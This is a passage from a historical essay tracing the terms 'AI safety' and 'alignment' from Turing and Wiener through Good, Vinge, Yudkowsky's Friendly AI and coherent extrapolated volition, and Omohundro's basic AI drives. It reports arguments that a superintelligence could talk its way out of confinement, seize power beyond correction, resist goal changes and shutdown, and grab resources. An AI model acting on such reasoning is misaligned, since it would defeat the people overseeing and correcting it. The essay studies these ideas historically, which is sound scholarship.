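# "AI safety" and "alignment": how the two terms and the futures they expect have changed since 1950

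## How a word can carry an expected future

"AI safety" and "AI alignment" are the usual English names for work that aims to keep artificial intelligence (AI) from doing serious harm. "AI safety" is the wider term and includes accidents, misuse and the loss of human control. "Alignment" concerns whether what an AI system tries to do matches what people want from it. Researchers, companies and governments use both terms, often loosely, and do not agree on the boundary between them. The worry is older than either name. Scientists were already warning in the 1950s about machines that might escape their makers' control.

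Most of the harms from AI had not happened when people first wrote about them, and many still have not. A road-safety engineer can count crashes, but someone writing about dangerous AI in 1965 had to imagine the machine, guess when it would arrive and say what it would do wrong before recommending anything. Parts of these imagined futures remained associated with the terms people later chose. Whether they still limit what researchers study and what governments say is partly a historical question, and historians and sociologists have developed ways to study it.

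### Words, concepts and anticipations

The main tools come from *Futures Past* (2004), the English edition of a book of essays that the historian Reinhart Koselleck published in German in 1979. His field was conceptual history, the study of how the meanings of important words change and what effects those changes have at the time.

He starts by separating words from concepts. Every concept attaches to a word, but most words are not concepts. A clear context can make an ordinary word unambiguous, but a concept stays ambiguous because it combines many experiences and arguments that no other word fully covers. His example is "state", which combines rule over a territory, law-making, courts, administration, taxes and an army. He quotes Nietzsche's claim that "only that with no history can be defined". "Alignment" is still an ordinary word when a mechanic uses it about car wheels, but in AI it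 has become a concept in this sense and is unlikely to have a clean definition.

People fight over concepts, and they sometimes use a concept before the thing it describes exists. *Begriffsgeschichte and Social History* (1979), whose first word is German for "conceptual history", illustrates this with an 1807 memorandum by the Prussian reformer Hardenberg. Prussian law still sorted people into unequal estates, such as nobles and peasants, but Hardenberg wrote of the "citizens" of all estates. His word, *Staatsbürger*, was new. It was not in the civil code, and Prussians lacked the political rights it implied. He used it to attack the old order. Marwitz, one of his opponents, understood this. When fellow nobles presented themselves to the chancellor as "inhabitants" of Brandenburg, Marwitz objected that by using this word they gave up the rights they had come to defend.

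Koselleck uses two further categories to describe how a word can express expectations that go beyond what has happened so far. The space of experience is what people have lived through or learned from others and can draw on. The horizon of expectation is what they think is coming, including their hopes, fears, plans and calculations. Both exist in the present. He calls experience a space because memories are present together, like things in a room, and expectation a horizon because a horizon recedes as one walks towards it. He illustrates the second metaphor with a Soviet joke in which Khrushchev announces that communism is already on the horizon, and a puzzled listener looks up "horizon" and finds that it is a line that retreats as one approaches.

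In Koselleck's account, experience and expectation stayed close for most of European history. Two hundred years ago peasants made up as much as 80 percent of the population in many parts of Europe, and what grandparents had seen was a good guide to what grandchildren would see. People did have enormous expectations about the end of the world, but these reached beyond this life, so no event within it could refute them, and a failed prophecy only made the next one seem likelier. During the eighteenth century, expectations about this world began to diverge from experience, and "progress" became the name for the gap. Machiavelli had advised people who wanted to foresee the future to look at the past. Kant thought that kind of forecast was hardly a forecast, because the future would be better than the past, since it ought to be. Koselleck concedes that his picture of peasant life is too simple,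 and his witnesses are mostly educated Europeans, many of them German. His dates may therefore not fit other places, but the distinction between experience and expectation does not depend on them.

The word "revolution" went through the whole change. Its Latin root means a turning back, and seventeenth-century political writers used it that way. Ancient theory held that constitutions moved in a circle. Monarchy decays into tyranny and is replaced by aristocracy, which decays into oligarchy and is replaced by democracy, which decays into mob rule until one man takes over and the circle restarts. Copernicus had used the word in the title of his 1543 book on the orbits of heavenly bodies, and as late as 1694 the French Academy's dictionary gave planetary motion as its main sense. After England had passed from a king to parliament, then to Cromwell, and then to another king, Hobbes wrote, "I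 have seen in this revolution a circular motion."

After 1789 that sentence would have baffled most readers, because "revolution" now referred to a future condition nobody had seen. By 1842 a French scholar thought people needed reminding that the word had once meant a return. The new word "revolutionary" described a type of person with a duty to act. People also began to speak of making a revolution on purpose, an idea Koselleck calls previously unutterable.

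Koselleck argues that older political concepts mostly collected experience that people already had, while many modern ones are anticipations. He makes the point with a German pun on *Begriff*, concept, and *Vorgriff*, anticipation, and gives the rule as a formula: "The lesser the experience, the greater the expectation." His evidence includes a family of words built on *Bund*, or league. Late medieval Germans settled on *Bund* only after alliances between towns and between nobles had worked often enough to need a general name. Around 1800, writers coined *Bundesstaat*, federal state, drawing on what they knew of the failing Holy Roman Empire but with a future constitution in mind. Kant's *Völkerbund*, a league of peoples, referred to a worldwide order that had never existed but that Kant thought reason required.

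Words of this last sort describe a future and also urge people towards it or away from it. Kant's "republicanism" meant the path to a republic, and anyone who accepted the word accepted a duty to keep moving towards one. The English translation of *Futures Past* calls such terms "concepts of movement". *Creating certainty where there is none* (Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat, 2025) translates the term as "mobilising concept" and applies the idea to AI. "AI safety" fits the description well enough, because it refers to a condition that nobody claims to have reached with the most powerful machines and encourages people to work towards it.

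The formula also works in reverse. Koselleck suggests that once people have tried a republic or a democracy, they can correct their expectations by what they have seen, and they become more cautious as they gain experience. The same ought to happen with AI as real systems replace imagined ones. We can check the texts to see whether it has.

### How a promise becomes a requirement

The sociology of expectations, a branch of the study of science and technology, examines how an expectation alters what an engineer or a civil servant does next week, which a history measured in centuries does not show. Its basic idea is the performative expectation, a stated expectation that changes what people do now and so may help or hinder its own fulfilment.

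In *Promising technology*, Van Lente (1993) states the central claim: "promises are converted into requirements". In rough outline, someone says that a technology will matter, and if enough people find that credible, the promise becomes an agenda, a list of things to investigate with money and staff behind it. Others notice the activity and conclude that they cannot stay out. By then the hope has become a target that engineers have to hit, and a manager who ignores it must explain why.

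Van Lente watched this happen in membrane technology, the fine filtering of liquids and gases. The people he met at conferences talked less about problems that needed a filter than about what Shell was planning, what Japan was funding and how far the Californian firms had got. They were afraid of being left behind. Firms took each other's efforts as proof that the field was real, which drew in more effort. One interviewee told him that if a university was now studying the history of membrane technology, there must be something in it. Studying talk about the future can therefore become part of that talk.

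Expectations seem to matter most early on. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, stress the stage before a technology reaches the market, when its practical value is unproven but investors must keep funding it. By 2006 the approach was established enough for Borup, Brown and colleagues to introduce it in a journal editorial, *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*. The Expectations Network's *About the network* page, which gives stem cells and nanotechnology as examples of new fields, observes that early hype often turns out vastly larger than the results. But a technology can also exceed its forecasts, and the case studies are far better at showing how a promise gains influence than at estimating how many promises are fulfilled.

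This research began with promises, and AI safety deals largely in warnings, but the same mechanism applies with little change. Somebody says that a certain kind of machine will be dangerous, a funder pays for research on the danger, and eventually a company that builds such machines without a safety team is expected to explain why it has none. Audétat (2022), in *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention*, asks why pessimistic stories about AI and disruption have done so well in the media.

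Warnings differ from promises in that a successful warning prevents the event that would have proved it right. Koselleck recalls that the French minister Turgot, with the beheading of Charles I of England in mind, urged reforms on Louis XVI to spare him the same end. Louis did not reform enough and was beheaded. If he had listened and lived, later readers might well have considered Turgot an alarmist.

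A related term from the same research, "sociotechnical imaginary", means a picture of a future society and its technology that a whole community or nation shares and that institutions maintain through their plans, laws and budgets. An imaginary is more widely shared and lasts longer than an expectation, which can belong to one laboratory and last a year.

### Four questions for any text about AI

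Modern arguments about AI rely on a handful of technical terms.

A language model is a program that calculates which words are likely to come next in a text. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, runs on one.

Developers make such a model by training it. They feed huge quantities of text to a network with a vast number of adjustable values, called weights, and an automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the network's predictions. Further training turns the predictor into an assistant that answers questions. Garibay-Petersen and colleagues point out that in the most popular models the weights then stay fixed. A chatbot that appears to learn during a conversation is therefore working from the text of that conversation.

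Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do roughly the full range of human mental work. Definitions differ, and which one a forecaster uses can change the predicted arrival date by years.

Superintelligence means AI far better than the best humans at nearly all mental tasks.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A disaster could kill millions of people without being existential.

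To identify the future that a text takes for granted, a reader can ask four questions: what kind of machine does the author expect, when will it arrive, what harm will it do, and who must act? These questions apply to a lecture from the 1950s as well as a government paper from 2026.

In a 2023 passage about AGI that Garibay-Petersen and colleagues quote, Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, wrote that "It will be able to do everything that a human brain can", with no practical limits on memory or speed. He is describing a general machine and measuring it against a person. In the preceding sentence, he writes that AGI will come "once developers can generalize a learning algorithm". This condition has no year attached, so the forecast can never be late. Gates describes a gain and does not mention harm. Developers are the only people who do anything in the passage. Governments do not appear,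 and the public appears only as part of the "we" who will "have" the machine, which could mean a firm, a country or mankind.

If a text leaves one of these questions unanswered, for example by mentioning no harm or no government, the omission shows what its author felt able to leave out. The questions also help to separate experience from expectation within a single passage. In the same year, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors wrote that AI "has already surpassed human abilities in narrow domains", which is a report. They added that such systems "can be replicated by the millions", which is a possibility they infer from the nature of software. Much of the dispute about AI is over how far reports of what it has already done justify expectations of this kind.

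### Where the method stops

Conceptual history can explain why people spoke as they did, but it cannot show whether they were right. Koselleck's discussion of Lorenz von Stein illustrates this. Stein argued in 1852 that Prussia lacked the conditions for a working parliamentary constitution, and that a government in serious conflict with a constitution wins. He turned out to be right. Koselleck greatly admires the essay but declines to judge it by what happened next. The outcome also depended on accident, above all on Bismarck, so whether a forecast comes true does not settle whether it was sound. Similarly, showing that a warning about AI resembles older prophecies, or that it suited the people who gave it, does not refute the warning, because testing it requires evidence about machines.

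The method also relies on written sources, and therefore on people whose writing was published. Koselleck himself warns against treating history as if it contained only what people put into words.

Reading a later word back into an earlier text risks attributing to people ideas they did not have, or had and rejected. Neither the German peasants who rose in 1525 nor their enemies thought they were making a revolution; historians gave their war that label after 1789. The Protestant princes and towns of the Schmalkaldic League never called themselves a *Bund*, because Luther held that only God could make one.

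Searching only for an exact word misses everyone who discussed the same thing in other terms. Koselleck therefore traces both the meanings a word has had and the names a thing has had. Tracing the names matters a great deal for AI, because the early warnings had no common label. He also allows historians to use a later term for an earlier period, such as "state" for the High Middle Ages, provided they keep their own vocabulary separate from that of their sources. By this rule, historians can call a 1960 essay a contribution to AI safety, as long as they remember that its author had never heard the phrase.

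## Texts from 1950 to 1999: warnings without a common name

The people who warned about powerful machines between 1950 and 1999 had no shared name for their subject. Over the same years, engineers used "safety" as a technical word with a different meaning, first about aircraft and missiles and later about software.

### Turing's radio talk

The oldest of these texts, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951), may not be a warning. It argues against the common claim that "you cannot make a machine to think for you". The mathematician Alan Turing gave it as a talk on *The '51 Society*, a BBC discussion programme from Manchester. Two regular panellists, Max Newman and Peter Hilton, had worked with him at Bletchley Park, the British wartime code-breaking centre, so they knew what machines could do with problems that had defeated clerks.

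Turing imagined a machine that would learn like a schoolchild. A teacher would use two keys, one for pleasure and one for pain, and the machine would consult its memory of earlier choices before making a new one. He expected machines to overtake people quickly once they could think this way. They would not die, and they could sharpen each other's wits. At some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control", as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872).

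He gave no date, did not describe what the machines would do with their control, and did not propose that anybody prevent it. He expected opposition from intellectuals afraid of losing their jobs, but thought they were probably mistaken, since they would have plenty to do trying to understand what the machines were saying. The tone is playful, and it is hard to tell how much the prospect bothered him.

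### Wiener and the man who wrote the checkers program

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Bynum's *Norbert Wiener's Vision* traces the field to wartime work on an anti-aircraft cannon. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) disputes the belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it, and that people can therefore always step in and change its course.

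Wiener's main evidence was a program that played checkers. The simplest kind of game-playing program scores each possible move, using fixed weights for things like pieces gained and freedom to move, and plays the move with the highest score. A learning program also stops from time to time to review its past games, works out which weights would have fitted the won games best, and plays on with those. After 10 to 20 hours of this, the checkers program could beat the man who had programmed it. Wiener concluded that such machines "escape from the completely effective control of the man who has made them".

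Speed made this dangerous, because a machine can finish its task long before anybody understands how it is doing it. Wiener compared the human operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who falls over because he cannot sense his body's position. An off switch is not much help to an operator who cannot tell when to press it. If a bottle factory runs on a program for maximum productivity, unsold stock may bankrupt the owner before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

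He applied the same reasoning to nuclear war. He thought it quite likely that learning machines would one day program the launch of nuclear weapons. They would have to learn from a war game, because fighting enough real nuclear wars to teach them would probably wipe out humanity. If the game's rules for victory differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points even as the nation was destroyed. He concluded that before people start a process they cannot interrupt, they need to check that the machine's purpose is the one they really want, and not "a colorful imitation of it".

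Friends told him that a machine would play master-level chess in 10 to 25 years, but he declined to make his own estimate. He did predict, in a Cold War newspaper report reprinted on the website Afflictor, that robot factories would become established in 10 or 20 years.

Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. "A machine is not a genie," he wrote (extract in *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, Today in Science History). He argued that a machine has no will, and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own or subsidiary ones that it derives from them by the programmer's rules. Anyone who thought otherwise, he said, either believed in magic or thought the human will was an illusion.

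Samuel was right that his program had no will, but most of Wiener's argument does not depend on machines having one. The bottle factory has no will either. Its owner wanted profit but specified output, so the factory made surplus bottles by following exactly the kind of derived intention that Samuel found harmless. Samuel's reply does weaken another passage, in which Wiener says that we want a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, and that nobody can be completely both. He supposes that clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their Roman masters. Here Wiener moves from a machine that takes its orders too literally to one that rules its owner, without explaining how the first becomes the second.

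Samuel did not change his mind. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, noted that Wiener had seen no great harm in computers in 1952, partly because he thought they would always remain far simpler than brains, but had later developed an "almost paranoid obsession" with automation. Koselleck supposed that expectations grow more cautious as experience accumulates. Wiener's expectations grew more alarming as the machines he could observe improved, while Samuel, who knew the checkers program better than anybody, drew the opposite conclusion from it.

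### Good's explosion and its condition

Irving John Good was a statistician who had worked under Turing at Bletchley Park. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, begins: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." The famous argument comes a few pages later and takes up one paragraph:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever.
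2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is thus the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

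The first three steps are close to true by definition. The fourth is a claim about the world that Good did not defend. It requires that each improvement does not make the next one too much harder to find. If the difficulty of design rises faster than the ability of the designers, growth slows. Good also compared the machine with any single man, but thousands of engineers build on one another's results, and a machine could beat each of them without beating all of them together. Neither objection shows that an explosion is impossible. Researchers now try to test the idea against real systems.

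Good did answer a different objection, which B. V. Bowden had raised on British television in 1962. Bowden said that a machine with a man's intelligence would be pointless, because it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good replied, without giving a calculation, that anyone who could build such a machine could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the cost.

Good also estimated what the machine might be worth. Someone had put the value of the economist John Maynard Keynes to the world at £100,000 million or more, and Good suggested a million times that for the machine, a "megakeynes", though he added that "the sign is uncertain". He thought the machine would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely, but might also make it redundant. He also wondered whether the machine could feel pain, and whether it would be right to dismantle it once it was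 obsolete.

The strangest part is the condition of docility, under which people learn how to control the machine from the machine itself, after they have built it. Good did not say how to make it docile, or how anyone would check its advice. He had come closer to the later idea of alignment in 1959, when he wrote that the outcome might be utopia or extermination, and that the important thing would be to give such machines the aim of serving human beings. By 1965 he kept little of this beyond the condition of docility, and some later readers left out even that. Yudkowsky quotes the paragraph in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* but stops just before the condition, although few people have worried more about controlling such machines.

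Good thought it "more probable than not" that somebody would build the machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, but his guess about the design was much closer. He expected a very large artificial neural network that learns through positive and negative reinforcement and is good at language, although he imagined tiny radio transmitters connecting the neurons. The image of an explosion was not entirely his own. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser 2012), a series that collects early ideas on the subject, quotes the mathematician John von Neumann on automata that build more complex automata, a process that "can become explosive".

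### Weizenbaum's objection to good machines

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, feared a danger that existing computers already posed. In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a short program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements back into questions. ELIZA understood nothing, yet his secretary, who had watched him write it, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private, and some psychiatrists seriously proposed automated therapy.

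His 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason* grew out of that shock. Weizenbaum argued that computers ought not to do some things even if they can, such as judging a defendant or treating a patient, because these require wisdom and someone who has lived a human life. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, had asked what a judge knows that we cannot tell a computer, and thought the answer was "nothing". Weizenbaum objected to the question itself, which he thought showed what had gone wrong.

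He also wrote about the secret American bombing of Cambodia, during which Pentagon computers had turned true reports of the strikes into false ones for the government leaders who read them. He thought large programs had grown so tangled that nobody understood them and everyone could blame them. In his view, the harm was already under way, and it was up to scientists and professionals to act, since they could refuse to take part.

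Wiener's main worry was that a machine might pursue a purpose other than the one its owner intended. Solving that problem would not have answered Weizenbaum, who considered even an obedient and effective automatic judge an obscenity. His objection therefore fits badly into a history of alignment and is closer to later arguments about who should be making decisions at all.

### Vinge's thirty years

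Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics and wrote science fiction, presented *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) at a symposium co-sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center. He predicted that the technical means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly after. He called this event a singularity because existing models of the world would stop working at that point. He thought it might come through AI, computer networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, or biology.

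Vinge knew that enthusiasts had been promising greater-than-human intelligence for thirty years, so he gave specific dates. He would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030, a range that has four years left as of December 2026. He based the estimate largely on the steady growth of computer hardware. At a workshop in 1992, most participants had predicted machines as powerful as the brain in ten to forty years. A minority thought that single neurons might do far more computation than people supposed, in which case the computers of 1992 would fall short of the brain by a factor of up to ten billion. Unusually for this literature, Vinge also described what the world would look like if he was wrong. Hardware growth would level off in the early 2000s because people would be unable to automate the increasingly complex work of design.

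Vinge complained that Good had described runaway machine intelligence without facing its worst consequences. Such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He argued that confinement would fail because a mind that thinks a million times faster than its captors would have what felt to it like years to compose "helpful advice" that happened to set it free. Built-in rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable, and competition would favour the more dangerous kind. Laws against building such machines would only ensure that somebody else built one first. He thought people would still have some freedom to set the initial conditions, but admitted that it might not be clear how to use it.

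His argument about confinement assumes, without giving a reason, that the confined machine would want to leave. His argument about competition does not depend on that assumption and has held up better.

### "Safety" as an engineer's word

None of these authors called his subject "AI safety", though engineers had been arguing about safety for decades. *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* (Leveson, 2003), parts of which come from the computer scientist Nancy Leveson's 1995 book *Safeware*, describes how one school of these engineers began. The United States Air Force lost 7,715 aircraft between 1952 and 1966, and investigators mostly blamed the pilots. Many flight engineers disagreed and said that safety had to be part of the design. The term "system safety" may have first appeared in a 1954 seminar paper by one of them, C. O. Miller.

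Ballistic missiles settled the argument, because they had no pilots to blame for accidents. The Air Force had 71 Atlas F missiles, and four of them blew up in their silos within 18 months of entering service. In one case, the designers had sized the elevator's counterweights for raising a fuelled missile but had forgotten that it would have to come down still fuelled after a test. The elevator's drive failed when the missile was five feet from the bottom.

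Engineers usually made aircraft safer by investigating each crash, fixing the cause and flying again. This works for airliners, whose designs change slowly. With nuclear weapons, even the first accident was unacceptable, so engineers had to look for hazards before anything went wrong. The Air Force issued its first system safety specification in 1962, and in 1966 the Department of Defense required a safety programme in all development contracts.

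In *Safeware*, Leveson defined safety as "freedom from accidents or losses", in a passage that Ladkin quotes. She treats it as a property of a whole system, including the people who run it, and warns that serious accidents have happened while every component worked exactly as specified. Her best-known case, which she recounts in *The Therac-25*, is a software-controlled radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses to six people between 1985 and 1987.

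System safety and Wiener's article have much in common despite their different vocabularies. In his bottle factory example, an accident happens even though every component works as specified, and automatic weapons considerably influenced both lines of thought. But Leveson's engineers did not expect a missile to outthink them, and they looked for causes in design, procedure and management as much as in the hardware. They also had an institution that could make safety a condition of a contract. Nobody in the other group proposed a similar arrangement, and Vinge thought one would be useless.

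In *The First Law of Robotics* (1994), Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni brought the word "safe" to AI agents. They worked on "softbots", programs that carry out tasks on a computer for their users. In one example, which resembles Wiener's warnings, a user tells the agent to reduce disk use below 90 percent, and it does so by deleting irreplaceable files.

They took their title from the first of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws, which forbids a robot to harm a human being, and tried to turn part of it into logic. An instruction of the form *dont-disturb(C)* means that if a condition C holds at the start, it must still hold after every action in the agent's plan. In symbols, where W₀ describes the world at the start and Wⱼ describes it after action j:

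if W₀ ⊨ C, then Wⱼ ⊨ C, for every j

An agent is "safe" if it guarantees to keep all such constraints, even when directly ordered to break them. A weaker instruction, *restore(C)*, requires only that C hold again when the agent has finished, unless the goal rules that out. An agent that obeys this instruction is "tidy".

Suppose the user forbids the agent to delete any file that isn't backed up on tape. Before adding a deletion to its plan, the agent checks the effects against this constraint and finds a conflict. It can copy the file to tape first, or drop the deletion and look for another way to free space. If neither works, it refuses the task. The check takes little computation, but the method assumes that the agent knows everything relevant about the world and that nothing else in the world changes. Someone must also have listed what to protect, and the agent could destroy anything missing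 from the list and still count as "safe".

Weld and Etzioni cite Asimov and Leveson but neither Wiener nor Good. They asked how the safety of agents relates to the safety of software in general, and left the question open. Vinge expected competition to favor machines without strict rules, while Weld and Etzioni expected society to reject autonomous agents unless somebody could make them safe.

### How much of alignment was in Wiener

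Later readers have often recognized today's problem in Wiener's 1960 article. The LessWrong post *Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"* finds a "strong overlap" with the forum's discussions of AI risk and quotes the passages on the war game and the sorcerer's apprentice.

Wiener's warnings overlap with current concerns. He saw that a machine can do harm by succeeding at what someone told it to do, without malice or malfunction. In the war game, the machine learns from a score that stands in for what people want, and developers still struggle with systems that raise the score without doing what people want. He also saw that when a machine learns, its designer stops understanding how it reaches its conclusions, just when intervention might still help.

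Wiener's article lacks other parts of the modern problem. In it, somebody puts a purpose into the machine, and the danger is that the purpose is wrong. An owner who specified the right purpose would have little to fear from a machine that pursued it literally. Developers of a language model instead choose a training procedure, and the resulting system may pursue something that nobody specified, even if the procedure rewarded the right behaviour. Wiener's machine also does not stop its operators from switching it off. They find out too late that they should have. And he expected the human brain to stay ahead at some level "for a long time at least", so he did not have to ask how people could supervise something better than themselves at everything.

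Wiener wrote of the purpose "we" desire and of "what we actually wish for our country", as if a whole nation wanted the same things and the only difficulty were in specifying them. He proposed no method for specifying them, but he asked scientists to use their full imagination to examine where their new powers might lead.

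## Texts from 2000 to 2014: Friendly AI and the control problem

Between 2000 and 2014, a handful of writers turned the scattered warnings into a research project with an institute, a technical vocabulary and a fairly settled picture of the future they expected. The institute came first, and its founders intended it to build superhuman AI quickly.

### From hurrying AI to guarding against it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American AI theorist, was about twenty when he began planning the institute. He used Vinge's word "Singularity" for the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence, and he was in favour of it. In his mailing-list reply *Re: Singularity?* (1999), he guessed that AI researchers would need until 2020 if he wasn't in charge, and said he would like to have it done by 2005. His post *The next 100 months* (1999) is a wish list written as news items. In it, a "Singularity Institute",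 which did not exist when he wrote the post, borrows the planet's spare computing power for a day in July 2007 and announces that it is testing an AI.

Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Plan to Singularity*, gave a more serious version, with a target date of 2010. That was his estimate of the deadline rather than the likeliest date, because he expected nanotechnology, the engineering of molecule-scale machines, to wipe out the human race unless a superhuman mind arrived first to prevent it. The AI would begin as a "seed", a program less intelligent than a person but able to redesign itself, and then to redesign itself again with the intelligence it had gained. Volunteers would write the core software in the open, and an industry would grow up around it. The easiest path also required politicians not to interfere and supercomputer vendors to believe in the project or "turn a blind eye" when it was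 time to run the last program.

Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence on 27 July 2000, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*. On its tax forms, the institute gave its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". By September, Yudkowsky had marked large parts of the plan obsolete, according to the wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. He now thought a seed AI might take fewer resources than he had supposed, so a private team could design it without the volunteers or the industry. He turned to a small team because he had grown more optimistic about the engineering, although the choice later looked like a safety precaution.

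Attitudes towards AI itself changed gradually. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) counted badly made AI among the existential risks but still wanted a good one built soon after computers became fast enough. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) was much gloomier, writing that "the Earth is scheduled to vanish in a puff of tiny smiley faces" made by an AI that well-meaning researchers had trained to make people smile. He also admitted to a huge philosophical blunder at sixteen, when he had thought he need only start a powerful self-improving process and "wave it cheerily on its way". He did not acknowledge that there was a problem until he was twenty.

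The Singularity Institute dropped the wording on its tax forms in 2007. In its 2011 strategic plan, it gave its mission as ensuring that "the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society", without specifying who would create it. It listed safety first among its values and compared it to the extra margins engineers build into a bridge. In 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky told readers of his website to forget the word "Singularity", which had picked up "all sorts of unsavory connotations".

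In 2006, a sceptic on the Fight Aging! page *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th* asked why people who dreaded the singularity worked so hard to accelerate it. The sceptic knew the usual answer, that a careful group had to reach it before a careless one, but thought it at best unclear whether hurrying or waiting was safer.

### Friendly AI and the single chance

In a nearly book-length text from 2001, Yudkowsky defined Friendly AI as the production of "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" in AI systems advanced enough to make plans about the real world. The definition also covered any more powerful system, so he ruled out methods that relied on the AI having limited intelligence or believing something false.

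His reason for expecting a single chance went roughly like this:

1. An AI that can improve itself might go from modest ability to superintelligence in weeks or even hours.
2. It could then develop advanced nanotechnology, which would give it nearly absolute physical power.
3. From that point nobody could unplug it or repair its goals unless it agreed.
4. The first version to get that far must therefore contain no error from which people could not recover. His phrase was "Get it right the first time".

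Yudkowsky called these assumptions conservative in an engineer's sense. Someone forecasting a toll bridge's revenue should assume half the expected traffic, but the engineer designing the bridge should assume ten times the traffic, most of it heavy trucks. He also argued that if a superhuman AI endangers billions of people and a faulty traffic-control AI endangers a few million, a 0.1 percent chance of the first matters as much as the certainty of the second. This is a reason to plan for a sudden leap even if one is improbable. But Yudkowsky also wrote that he thought a sudden leap was the most likely outcome. Because the same scenario was both his precaution and his forecast, readers who agreed to plan for it could easily come away believing it was likely.

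Yudkowsky thought programmers would almost certainly make errors, so his approach did not depend on their writing perfect rules. He divided the work into three problems: what a Friendly AI should decide (content), how it could learn this (acquisition), and how to make it want to learn it (structure). He considered the third unique to Friendly AI. His solution was an AI that treats its own goals as a guess about something outside itself, and its programmers' statements as evidence. If a programmer types "You have been Fierndly" and then corrects the spelling, the AI can learn that the programmer meant something and that the keystrokes can misreport it. Later it can learn that the programmer's thinking may also go wrong. Such an AI would try to find out what its makers really wanted, which Wiener's bottle factory had no way to do.

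One of the cruder safeguards has the AI count the improvements it has made to itself while no programmer was watching. At 50,000 it stops pursuing further growth and calls the programmers, and at 51,000 it suspends itself until they arrive.

AI programmers were the people who had to act, and Yudkowsky was the institute's only available expert on Friendliness. He opposed regulation because he expected Congress to adopt unbreakable Asimov-style commands and doubted that any law could guarantee a Friendly result in a form a court could check. He also opposed delay, arguing that faster computers would let less skilled people build an AI by trial and error but would not make a Friendly one any easier to build. His comparison leaves out the extra time that delay would give researchers to work on Friendliness.

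### What humanity would want if it knew more

The 2004 essay addressed what goals a Friendly AI should have. In its example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A follows his decision but doesn't help him. Yudkowsky used "volition" for what Fred would choose if he knew the facts, and proposed extending the idea to everyone alive. He defined humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", were more like the people we wish we were, and had grown up further together.

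A superhuman AI would model each person's mind, estimate how that person's wishes would change under these improvements, and act only where the results agreed. It would be more cautious when the improved wishes were hard to predict ("spread"), contradicted one another ("muddle"), or would be hard to explain to the person's present self ("distance"). The strength and clarity of a preference would count as well as the number of people who held it, so a weak and muddled preference of 60 percent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10 percent. Preventing something would take less agreement than bringing something about.

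CEV was only a starting point. It would first work out what program people would want in its place, so that the programmers' mistakes need not be permanent. Yudkowsky called the programmers "ordinary shmucks" with no right to a bigger vote than anyone else. They could have the power to stop the program but not to steer it, perhaps through a "Last Judge" who would look at the predicted outcome once and answer yes or no.

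Yudkowsky raised several of the hardest objections himself. If 80 percent of people turned out to be selfish even after extrapolation, they might vote to exclude the rest. He called this a real possibility but declined to prohibit it, because a programmer who tampered with the process until it gave the "right" result would be taking over the world. Burden (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, notes that the essay leaves open how much agreement counts as coherence. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* adds that people's values might not converge at all and that such a program would be enormously difficult to write. Yudkowsky wrote in the essay that parts of it had become obsolete within two days.

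The scheme aims to be fair but gives the public very little to do. People would take part as minds for the AI to model, and a private team would choose how to model them. Yudkowsky thought arguing about the outcome was a dangerous distraction from the technical work, so he allowed 48 hours of such speculation on his mailing list in return for a 10-dollar donation to the institute.

### Drives, and a proposal for safety engineering

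Yudkowsky had mostly warned about machines with the wrong goals. Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a machine with a harmless goal, such as winning at chess, could also be dangerous. He reasoned from what goals have in common:

1. Suppose a machine has a goal, can predict the effects of its actions, and picks the ones that serve the goal best.
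2. A more capable machine will do better at almost any goal, so it has a reason to improve itself and to make its choices more consistent.
3. If someone changed its goal, it would stop working towards the present one. By the standard of the present goal that is a loss, so it has a reason to resist the change.
4. It cannot win at chess once someone has switched it off, so it has a reason to prevent that too.
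5. Energy, computing power and money help with nearly everything, so it has a reason to acquire more of them, whoever owns them now.

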